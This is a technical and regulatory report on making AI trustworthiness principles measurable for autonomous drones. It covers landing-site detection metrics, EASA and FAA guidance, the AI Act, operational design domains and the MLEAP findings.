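# Turning AI trustworthiness principles into measurable, testable properties for autonomous aerial systems

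## What does it mean to make a trustworthiness principle testable?

A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board, together with its ground equipment and radio links. Most drones still rely on a remote pilot for critical decisions, but artificial intelligence is taking over a growing part of the work. Regulators, armed forces and manufacturers agree on general principles for this AI: it should be robust, people should be able to understand its outputs, and a human should keep effective oversight. No test can show whether a drone has met these principles, because they don't specify a quantity to measure. Making a principle testable means replacing it with a statement about the drone that a measurement could prove false, then taking that measurement in conditions like those of real flight.

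Computer vision software on a drone picks out obstacles, terrain and other aircraft in camera images. Other software decides how to respond, for instance which route to take or whether a patch of ground is fit to land on, and control software turns the decision into motor commands. Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues describe two control methods in *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*. With reinforcement learning, software learns to fly by trial and error, often in a simulator, from rewards for good outcomes. Model predictive control calculates the best commands at every moment from an explicit mathematical model of the aircraft. Bolck and colleagues judge model predictive control easier to certify because it handles the aircraft's limits explicitly and engineers can trace what it does.

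A learned component is a part of the drone's software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. In ordinary software, a programmer writes rules that a colleague can read. To train a network to recognise people, engineers instead give it many labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. No one writes a rule for what a person looks like from forty metres up. The network may recognise people well, but it also makes errors that a human looking at the same picture typically would not.

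### Why conventional certification does not carry over

Aviation engineers gain confidence in software through a long-established process called development assurance. They write down what the system must do, break each requirement into more detailed ones until they reach the code, and test each piece of code against the requirement it implements. They must justify or remove any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

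The upper part of this procedure still works for a learned component, because "The drone shall not land on people" is still a good requirement. But nobody can take the next step down and restate it as a rule about pixels, and no single number inside the network corresponds to it. For this reason, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds existing standards such as DO-178, which covers airborne software, insufficient for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps written requirements for the system as a whole and proposes "learning assurance" for the layers that come from training. The evidence for learning assurance concerns whether the training data are correct and representative, and whether the model performs well on unseen data.

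Much of that evidence is statistical. It shows how often the component was right on a particular sample, and the result depends heavily on what the testers chose to count.

### The principles

Several bodies have published lists of principles that overlap heavily. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics, including "valid and reliable", "safe" and "explainable and interpretable". EASA (2026) groups its framework for aviation under AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics.

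Robustness, explainability and human oversight recur in all of these, and they most directly affect whether a flight ends safely. Privacy also matters when a camera passes over gardens, but a privacy failure does not cause a crash.

The European principles also appear to have few agreed measures. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack, 2024) reviewed 63 publications and found well-developed metrics for fairness but less developed ones for the other six principles. The survey is somewhat weaker evidence on robustness and oversight. Its search terms included "bias", "fairness" and "explainability" but neither "robustness" nor "oversight", so it will have missed relevant work. The expert group followed up in 2020 with a self-assessment checklist, which helps developers put the principles into practice but does not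 measure how well a system meets them.

### From principle to evidence

Making a principle testable takes a series of steps. The table shows these steps for one principle, applied to a drone that must recognise a clear landing site. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general goal, without a quantity | Landing-site recognition should be robust |
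| Property | A statement that a test could show to be false | By day and at dusk, in dry weather and light rain, the drone rarely declares an occupied site clear |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Occupied sites declared clear, divided by all occupied sites in the test |
| Threshold | The value that counts as good enough | Below 1 in 1,000 in each combination of light and weather |
| Test protocol | Conditions, number of runs, measurements and the rule for pass or fail | Testers place people, animals and objects on sites to a written plan, fly set approaches and record each answer |
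| Evidence | The results and their uncertainty | Counts for each condition, with a record of every miss |

Every row depends on an unstated decision, such as what counts as "occupied". *See&Say* (Ghazanfari and Wei, 2026) presents a system that checks whether a delivery drone can safely drop its package on a marked pad, and compares it with a detector that flags the pad only when an object overlaps it. People standing around the pad do not trigger that detector, but *See&Say* counts the situation as unsafe. Under a narrower definition of "occupied", the same detector would score better on the same footage.

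A test must also specify how clear a site has to be. To find alternative drop zones, Ghazanfari and Wei draw circles on the image and accept those in which, for example, at least 95% of the pixels are safe. In a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres, the remaining 5% is about a third of a square metre, enough room for a standing person seen from above. Their system then ranks the candidates, so it would not necessarily choose such a circle. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) uses a stricter criterion, under which a site counts as a success only if it contains no high-risk element.

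Papers can use different names for the same error. *Image Segmentation to Identify Safe Landing Zones for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) calls an unsafe zone classified as safe a "false positive". *See&Say* treats the hazard as the thing to detect, so the same mistake is a false negative. Because a requirement for "a low false positive rate" could limit either the dangerous error or the harmless one, it is safer to state the property in words.

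The threshold has to come from the intended use. Suppose a drone makes an emergency landing once in 1,000 flights, examines one site, finds that site occupied one time in five, and wrongly clears one occupied site in 1,000. It will land on an occupied site about once in five million flights. A delivery drone that chooses a drop site on every flight, with the same camera, occupancy rate and miss rate, will choose an occupied site about once in 5,000 flights. The software's properties can't determine which of these rates is acceptable. NIST leaves the metrics and exact thresholds to human judgment. Very low limits are also difficult to demonstrate because they require a great many trials.

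Leaving the chain unfinished has practical consequences. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) examined SORA, a standard risk assessment for drone flights under which most civil operations over cities could not get authorisation. A drone's ability to find a safe landing place should lower the risk to people below, but the assessment gave no credit for it because nobody had set well-defined requirements for it. The paper proposed such requirements. According to a follow-up, *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), they specify the kinds of area where the drone may land and the protocol for testing that it lands there.

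### When a good score hides the dangerous error

A complete chain can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a metric measures the principle it is meant to represent, and landing sites are a clear example of how it fails.

The natural metric for image software is accuracy, the share of pixels it labels correctly. Ghazanfari and Wei selected 120 video frames from three suburban scenes in Fairfax, Virginia, and had a human annotator mark the safe and unsafe areas. One of the systems they tested on these frames used RT-DETR, a detector that its developers had trained on everyday photographs. They tuned it to recognize ten kinds of object seen from the air, including pedestrians and buses, and a second program outlined whatever it found. Of the pixels this combination flagged, 99% were unsafe, but it found only 8% of all the unsafe pixels. It was unlikely to detect hazards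 outside the ten categories.

The detector's accuracy on those frames was 59%, which was low enough to raise suspicion only because the yards were cluttered. The published figures imply that roughly 44% of the pixels were unsafe. Over an open field where 5% of the pixels are unsafe, a detector that missed the same share of unsafe pixels would label all the safe pixels and a few of the unsafe ones correctly, for an accuracy of just over 95%. It could pass a 95% accuracy test while missing more than nine-tenths of the unsafe pixels.

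Ranking systems by accuracy can also put them in the wrong order. The table compares three methods from the same experiment, using the averages that Ghazanfari and Wei report.

| Method | Accuracy | Unsafe pixels missed | Safe pixels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for ten object types (RT-DETR) | 59% | 92% | under 1% |
| Flatness estimated from depth | 81% | 38% | 1% |
| Detector told to look for flat ground (DINO-X) | 63% | 14% | 52% |

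A buyer who chose by accuracy would pick the depth method, which misses well over twice as much hazard as the flat-ground detector. But the flat-ground detector rejects half of the usable ground. A test that limits missed hazards must therefore also limit rejected clear sites, because otherwise a drone that refused to land anywhere would pass by missing no hazards.

Other common image metrics share part of the problem. *VisLanding* (2025), a system that finds landing zones with a single camera, reports scores averaged over classes, including intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Averaging over classes keeps a large empty field from dominating the score, but it does not give a separate score for a person standing in the field, who may fill only a few dozen pixels of a large class.

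Researchers get closer to the principle by counting sites or landings. The 2021 image-segmentation study measures how often unsafe zones are classified as safe, which is nearly the metric in the landing example. *Visual-based Safe Landing for UAVs in Populated Areas* (2022) gets closer still, with a main metric that counts the simulated missions in which the drone lands without hitting a human figure. It also tracks near misses, where a figure ends up within 1 or 1.5 metres of the landing point. However, a whole landing yields only one result, while an image yields many thousands of pixels, and the people in this study were virtual. These limitations may explain why such measurements are uncommon. The 2022 follow-up on emergency landing reviewed runtime monitors, which are simpler components that watch a learned component in flight, and found that researchers had rarely studied how much safety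 the monitors add to the whole system.

Robustness concerns performance across conditions, so a single overall miss rate can be misleading. Suppose a test includes 1,000 occupied sites, 900 by day and 100 at dusk, and the drone misses none by day and eight at dusk. The overall miss rate is 0.8%, but the rate at dusk is 8%, which is the relevant figure for a drone that makes its deliveries in the early evening. The threshold in the landing example therefore applies to each condition separately.

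No single property covers the whole principle. NIST, following an international standard, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and extends the goal to uses not initially anticipated. A test protocol can cover only circumstances its designers thought of. A drone that passes the landing test has been shown to handle occupied sites only in the stated light and weather. It may still cope badly with a failing motor or a false satellite signal, so those need separate properties.

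### How much the AI decides, and who is underneath

How strict a threshold should be depends partly on whether a human can catch the error. EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels on this basis. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with the end user and no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a human, who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions, while a human oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has authority to decide and act, and a human either monitors it from a distance or is not involved. EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 only in June 2026.

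The same landing-site software can belong to different levels, depending on how it is used. If it highlights a site on the remote pilot's screen and the pilot flies the landing, it belongs to Level 1, and safety depends on how often the software and pilot together accept an occupied site. If the radio link has failed and the drone lands on its own, safety depends on the software's miss rate alone. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, so tests of the first case need to measure how many of the software's errors the pilot catches rather than assume the pilot catches most of them.

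European law sorts drone operations by risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), flights in the open category need no prior authorisation. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms at take-off, stay within 120 metres of the ground and, with narrow exceptions, remain in the remote pilot's sight. It may not fly over crowds or drop anything. An operation that does not meet one of these conditions normally moves to the specific category, where the operator must submit a risk assessment and obtain an authorisation or, for certain standard scenarios, make a declaration. The certified category covers the highest risks, such as carrying people or flying over crowds. It requires certificates for the drone and the operator, and may require a licence for the remote pilot, much as in crewed aviation.

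AI also affects which category a drone can fly in. EASA's FAQ *Drones (UAS)* distinguishes an automatic drone, which flies a preset route and needs a pilot to handle unforeseen events, from an autonomous one, which uses AI to handle them safely without a pilot. Autonomous drones may not fly in the open category, because its light system of checks cannot verify them to the necessary level, but they may fly in the other two. A delivery drone that lowers parcels into gardens is outside the open category anyway, since it drops material. Its operator will usually have to produce a risk assessment, which can include the measured proportion of occupied sites that the drone declares clear.

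## What do regulators and standards ask for, and where do they give numbers?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leave most of the numbers to the applicant, the company seeking approval for an AI system. They describe the kinds of evidence they expect, such as test results on data not used in training. The applicant then proposes metrics and thresholds, and the regulator decides whether to accept them. The firmest limits in the European texts are on which AI systems an applicant may submit at all.

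### How the AI Act reaches drones

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI that serves as a safety component. EASA drafts those rules, and its terms of reference for this work include drone manufacturers among the affected companies.

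The Act gives few numbers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively. The only number in Article 14 applies to an unrelated use, remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match.

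In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most of the Act's provisions, including those on high-risk systems, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to a Council of the EU document. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). EASA's timetable matters more to drone makers, because the requirements bind them only once they appear in aviation rules.

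### EASA's proposal and guidance

EASA published its first draft rules for AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its full title, given in a notice from the Czech Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. European aviation rules often give numbers in the means of compliance. For example, EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes require only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", and the accompanying means of compliance defines this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The means of compliance for AI could define a word like "robust" numerically in the same way.

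EASA's proposal is a general framework for all of aviation. It covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data, and EASA opened it for three months of comments, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for each domain, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). EASA's September 2026 list of recent work for Asia-Pacific regulators included the first proposal but no second one. That same month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward domain-specific requirements. EASA's slides from November 2025 show the rulemaking phase running until 2027.

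Until final rules exist, applicants work from EASA's concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA states that it is not definitive or detailed guidance, but EASA can apply it to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a question for one application. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA had already done this for several early applicants and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

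EASA published Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Reinforcement learning matters for drones because some flight controllers learn this way, and Issue 02 did not fully address it. EASA took comments until 12 August 2026 and still called the document a proposed issue in its September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators.

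### What applicants must show for each principle

EASA's guidance consists largely of numbered objectives, many of which begin "The applicant should". *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reproduces several of them. Objective DA-03, for example, leaves the applicant to define the parameters of the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which a learned component must work. The table shows how the work is divided between EASA and the applicant for each of the three principles. The right-hand column gives examples for a drone that looks for a clear landing site.

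| Principle | What EASA expects the applicant to show | Examples of what the applicant has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Good performance on independent data that reflect real operation, limits on the error to expect with new data, and stable outputs when inputs change slightly | Which errors to count, how many are acceptable, and how much glare or blur to add |
| Explainability | Engineers can justify the system's behaviour, and users can understand its outputs well enough to act on them | What the remote pilot must understand, and how quickly |
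| Human oversight | The human has a realistic role, with suitable training, alerts and means to override and recover | How long the pilot has to react, and what share of errors the pilot must catch |

EASA comes closest to requiring a number when it addresses robustness. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must choose suitable performance metrics, and Objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds". A generalisation bound is a limit, stated with a given level of confidence, on how often the component will be wrong on new data. The applicant must therefore produce a figure, but the objective does not specify how low it must be or which mathematical method to use.

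The choice of statistical method can greatly change the limit an applicant reports. Suppose a detector wrongly clears 10 of 10,000 occupied sites, an observed miss rate of 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose statistical result, adds a margin of √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the applicant could state with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 1.3%. An exact calculation for such counts gives a limit of about 0.17%. Both limits are valid if the testers drew the sites independently from the conditions of real use, but the first is almost eight times the second. An authority that received these figures from two companies might conclude that one detector was far safer, even though the test results were identical.

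Robustness also has to hold throughout the operational design domain. EASA expects evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). It suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells and checking each one for enough data and stable behaviour. The applicant chooses the cell size, and a large cell can hide a local failure just as an overall miss rate can.

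For explainability, EASA distinguishes engineers and investigators, who need to trace why a system behaved as it did, from remote pilots, who need enough information to decide what to do next. EASA's definition, as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, calls for information that is understandable, reliable and relevant, with an appropriate level of detail and at an appropriate time. Each of these qualities would need its own testable property. Timing is the easiest to test because it can be measured with a stopwatch. Reliability is much harder because testers must check whether the explanation reflects what drove the output. Where applicants cannot gain full insight into a model, EASA expects them to add other safety measures.

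Of the requirements, human oversight is the furthest from having a numerical threshold. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". An applicant could answer with a measurement, such as pilots in a trial rejecting 95 of 100 wrongly cleared sites within five seconds, or with a description of the screen and the training course. The description would show that pilots have the means to intervene, but not that they do so in time.

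### Where EASA sets firm limits

Aviation engineers assign each function a design assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause. Level A covers potentially catastrophic failures, and lower levels cover progressively milder ones. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially not accept learned components at levels A or B. Manufacturers can't avoid this limit just by placing a neural network inside a larger conventional system, because EASA doesn't lower the assurance level for that alone.

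EASA has also ruled out systems that keep learning in flight. *Navigating the Runway*, aviation training publisher Halldale's article on the proposal, quotes the agency as saying that learning must take place offline and that new versions must go through a controlled change process. The rule allows a controller that learned in a simulator and no longer changes after approval, but not one that adjusts itself after every delivery. This makes testing easier, because earlier trial results still apply to the software in use.

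These limits are easy to check, but they do not measure trustworthiness, because a frozen network at level C can still miss people on the ground.

### Does the proposal demand representative conditions?

Bolck and colleagues write that the NPA requires evidence from representative operational conditions. EASA's description supports part of this claim. The agency told Halldale that organisations must define an operational domain for each system, with training, validation and test data that "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate". Data could meet this requirement for an evening flight in rain without being collected on such a flight.

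According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), EASA's concept paper defines data as representative if its sampling follows the input distribution set by the applicant. The agency anticipates goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the data's distribution with the intended one. For example, if a tenth of deliveries will take place at dusk, about a tenth of the images should show dusk.

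The paper applies such tests to simulated data. Its method can show that a simulation contains the right mixture of conditions, but not that simulated images of dusk look like what the drone's camera would record at a real dusk. If "operational conditions" means actual flights, Bolck and colleagues' wording is somewhat stronger than EASA's, because an applicant could meet the statistical definition without any evidence from real flight.

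### The FAA and the joint industry standard

EASA began with a general framework, whereas the FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects. Under the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, applicants use existing certification procedures wherever these work. Where they don't, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method for that project and record it in an "issue paper". In the roadmap, the FAA treats drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights as suitable for gaining early experience because they put fewer people at risk.

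Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how this worked for a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude. The company replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network and deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function has assurance level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data, and test results showing that it met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA accepted this as a way to comply. The case shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network, but a drone that lands itself after losing its radio link has no pilot who can reject its decisions.

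In meetings with industry, the FAA has also named six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to use these characteristics to write requirements for each system, then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The examples in the table apply the characteristics to a landing-site detector.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Share of labelled sites that it classifies correctly |
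| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | What it reports over snow, if the domain excludes snow |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | How often it would clear an occupied site on new flights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | The probability that a "clear" answer is correct |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Whether slight glare turns "occupied" into "clear" |
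| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether the images include light rain at dusk |

These characteristics are closer to metrics than "robust" and "trustworthy", but they barely cover human oversight, and the applicant still sets the thresholds.

A joint standard could bring the two authorities closer together. The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE have been writing ED-324/ARP6983, which sets out how to develop a machine-learning component, from collecting data to installing the model on an aircraft. Its first release, scheduled for mid-2026, covers only assurance levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B.

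EASA worried mainly that the draft standard would come too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA objected that the draft concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the performance of the finished product. This objection matters for measurement because a company can document every training run and still produce a detector that misses people at dusk, which only tests of the detector would reveal. However, tests can cover only a sample of the conditions that a drone will meet. Records of how the developers chose the data help an authority judge what the sample left out.

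### Attempts at more measurable definitions

Some bodies outside civil aviation regulation have tried to define trustworthiness more precisely. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades transparency from Level 0 to Level 5 separately for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, Level 1 requires only documentation of how the system works. At Level 3, the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at Level 4, what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can largely determine a drone's level by checking which of these functions it has.

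The European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military capabilities, lists trustworthiness properties and metrics for them in an annex to its white paper on trustworthy AI in defence. A metric can show that one version of a system performs better than another, whereas two drones at the same IEEE level may differ greatly in the quality of their explanations. A drone could even reach Level 3 with a prompt, clear answer that is wrong. However, an IEEE level already includes a criterion for success, while a metric needs a threshold, which depends on the mission.

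The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that the weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but gives no number for what is appropriate. That year, the department and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up a centre to study how to measure calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do.

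### Who should set the thresholds?

In its September 2026 paper, EASA argues for leaving thresholds to applicants because the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool whose output someone checks fully and independently may need no qualification. A single limit for every landing-site detector would ignore these differences in risk and reliance.

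Aviation also uses AI in too many ways for one set of numbers, since the same framework has to cover drones, air traffic control, maintenance and pilot training. The regulatory team at CAE, a training and simulation company, told Halldale that the proposal sets high-level, technology-neutral requirements so that it can support AI in all these areas. Bailey reports that EASA also wants room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". A fixed limit based on the few systems approved today might soon be out of date.

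The main drawback of this freedom is that results become hard to compare. Companies can define an error differently, choose different operating conditions and calculate their bounds by different methods. They may not even describe operating conditions in the same way. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* finds that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define them. The authority must then judge each case largely on its own terms, which takes a great deal of expertise. An applicant also has an incentive to choose a metric on which its product does well.

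Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate European and American processes would force manufacturers to certify the same system twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They recommend that the FAA and EASA run joint pilot projects and work toward shared acceptance criteria, but they do not propose a universal threshold.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), a pilots' organisation, told Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other system in civil aviation, and that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority". Its joint position with the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (December 2025), calls for humans to keep full control in all operations. Read literally, this would bar a drone from choosing its own landing site, however low its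 miss rate. The position is easier to apply to an airliner with two pilots on board than to a drone whose link has failed, which may descend uncontrolled if software doesn't make the decision.

The ECA also warns that an AI system may stop giving answers at the edge of its operational design domain, or may invent them without telling the user. Testers could turn this concern into a measurable property by flying the drone beyond its stated conditions and recording how often and how quickly it alerts the pilot. The applicant and the authority would still have to agree on an acceptable rate.

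Proportionality is a strong reason to let thresholds differ between systems, but a much weaker reason to let metrics differ. An emergency-landing system and a delivery system can reasonably have different limits on the share of occupied sites they declare clear, but there is no comparable reason for them to use different definitions of "occupied" or different methods of calculating the uncertainty. McCormack takes a similar position, accepting that different uses need their own metrics and thresholds but calling for consensus on them within each use and for sector-level regulation. Aviation already has standards of this kind for systems that avoid other aircraft. For landing sites, a shared definition of an occupied site and a common method for reporting misses would let authorities compare products even if the permitted miss rate varied with the operation.

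## How are a drone's operating conditions defined so that tests can represent them?

Engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which a learned component must work. They list the parameters that matter, such as light, rain and height above the ground, with a permitted range for each, and state how often the values occur and in what combinations. They use this description to decide which images to collect and which flights to make.

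To judge whether a test set resembles real operation, testers need the joint distribution of conditions, which is the frequency of each combination, as well as the range and frequency of each condition separately. Suppose a tenth of deliveries take place at dusk and a fifth in rain. A test set of 1,000 images could match both figures with anywhere from 0 to 100 images of rain at dusk.

EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which applies to the whole aircraft system, from the operational design domain of each learned component. If the system's domain permits light rain, for example, the component's domain must also cover how rain affects its input, such as through droplets on the lens. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) starts from the parameters and kinds of data that a component can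 encounter in operation, whereas definitions for self-driving cars usually start from scenarios.

### From planned flights to a table of conditions

To fill the gap in EASA's guidance, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes a method with five steps:

1. Developers describe who will use the system, what the AI will do and how typical flights will go, including flights that leave the permitted conditions.
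2. They define the operational domain of the whole system. It covers scenery (fixed things such as airspace and buildings), environment (weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft itself and any others).
3. They break the system down into functions and mark those that a learned component performs.
4. They derive an operational design domain for each learned component.
5. They choose the component's inputs and architecture.

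In the fourth step, developers keep the system conditions that affect the component and translate them into quantities that its sensors can detect. They add properties of the sensors, such as resolution and noise, and check standards and existing datasets for anything they missed. Independent experts then review the list.

The result is a table in which each row includes or excludes a condition. These rows for a landing-site detector are illustrative.

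| Group | Condition | Status | Range | Share of flights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Surface | Included | Grass, paving, gravel | 60%, 30%, 10% | Survey of addresses |
| Environment | Light | Included | 50 to 100,000 lux | 10% below 400 lux | Light sensor |
| Environment | Snow on the ground | Excluded | Any | None | Weather report |
| Dynamic elements | Height above the site | Included | 5 to 40 metres | All heights on every flight | Laser altimeter |
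| Operating parameters | Dirt on the lens | Included | Up to 5% of its area | Unknown | Inspection before flight |

Each row of the table sets requirements for data and tests. The light row requires images and flights in light as low as 50 lux, and the snow row requires a test that the drone will not operate over snow. Developers assume that any condition missing from the table has no effect, and the framework requires them to validate that assumption.

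The table format cannot express rules that link several parameters. If a drone may fly in wind of up to 12 metres per second when empty but only 8 with a parcel, the table can include only the wider range, so it would appear to permit carrying a parcel in wind of 12 metres per second.

### The collision-avoidance case

The DLR researchers tried their method on PYCASX, research software that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. It uses one group of neural networks to recommend vertical manoeuvres and another to recommend horizontal ones. The case concerns aeroplanes above 10,000 feet rather than small drones, but it shows how the translation works.

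The vertical networks receive the relative altitude of the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes, so tests need to vary the relative altitude. Its permitted range is 10,000 feet above or below, because two aircraft that each climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute can close a gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, the component's maximum look-ahead time.

The finished table for the vertical networks has 16 rows. Seven hold a single fixed value, and some of these optimistically assume that the pilot reacts in zero seconds and GPS makes no errors. The researchers left the distribution blank in the other nine rows because it depends on data that developers have yet to collect. Until someone fills in those cells, nobody can check whether a dataset is representative. Filling them in from that same dataset would make the check circular, because the data would automatically match the distribution.

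The researchers judged that their method fully met eight of the eleven requirements they drew from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. They also compared their 18-row table for the horizontal networks with an earlier definition for the same task, which gave only six ranges. The earlier definition did not specify the type of aircraft, so developers could have included data from helicopters, which manoeuvre differently from aeroplanes. The longer table rules this out, but it could still omit relevant conditions.

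### Completeness and representativeness

A representative dataset contains conditions in the same proportions as real operation. Under EASA's definition, reproduced in its *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a complete dataset sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain. These goals conflict when some conditions are rare.

Suppose rain at dusk occurs on 0.5% of flights. A representative test set of 1,000 occupied sites would contain about five such cases. A detector that misses a fifth of occupied sites in rain at dusk would still have a 33% chance of detecting all five. A complete set might contain 200 sites from each of ten conditions. The detector would miss about 40 of the 200 sites in rain at dusk, which would reveal the weakness.

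The complete set gives a misleading average, however. If the detector misses 0.1% of sites in the other nine conditions, its average across the set is about 2.1%. To estimate the rate in operation, testers multiply the miss rate in each condition by the frequency of that condition and add up the results:

0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

The simple average was ten times too high. The calculation also shows that rain at dusk, which occurs on one flight in 200, accounts for half of all misses. Testers can therefore run many tests in rare conditions and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in actual flights, if they know those frequencies.

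### What the MLEAP project found

EASA said in its 2024 concept paper that it would draw partly on a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to complete its proposed means of compliance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project for EASA, with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. They tried existing methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding drone collisions using the ACAS Xu system.

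In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found that none of the tools they tested directly measured the completeness or representativeness of data. They describe the results as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis. They recommend combining several methods, some used before training and some after it, when the model's errors can reveal gaps in the data.

One trial shows how much depends on the expert's judgment. The team checked the ACAS Xu data, which are lookup-table entries rather than flight recordings, against its own expectations of representative data. It classed distances between aircraft of more than 2,000 feet as "safe", and 95% of the entries fell into that class. None fell between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. The team concluded that its classes were wrong, which is plausible, since two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second would cover 2,000 feet in two seconds. It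 declined to redraw the classes to fit the data, because the expectations have to come from knowledge of the task.

The team also marked the intruder speeds as inadequate, partly because they included zero, which is below an aeroplane's stalling speed. But a hovering drone has zero speed, so an operator flying near other drones would want those entries. EASA's full report presents these verdicts as a demonstration of the method, not a judgement on the data.

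The project's generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. This is a problem for drones that rely on cameras, because image software generally uses deep networks. Two attempts to compensate for unbalanced ACAS Xu data did not clearly improve performance on new data.

Galibert and colleagues found that mathematical proofs of robustness mostly cover small regions around particular inputs, while statistical tests cannot sample every possible input. They recommend using both together. How to score robustness inside the domain is a separate problem.

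### The arithmetic of coverage

Six parameters with five levels each, such as five wind strengths and five light levels, give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Ten 10-minute flights in each combination would take about 26,000 hours, or almost three years of continuous flight. A seventh parameter with five levels would multiply this by five.

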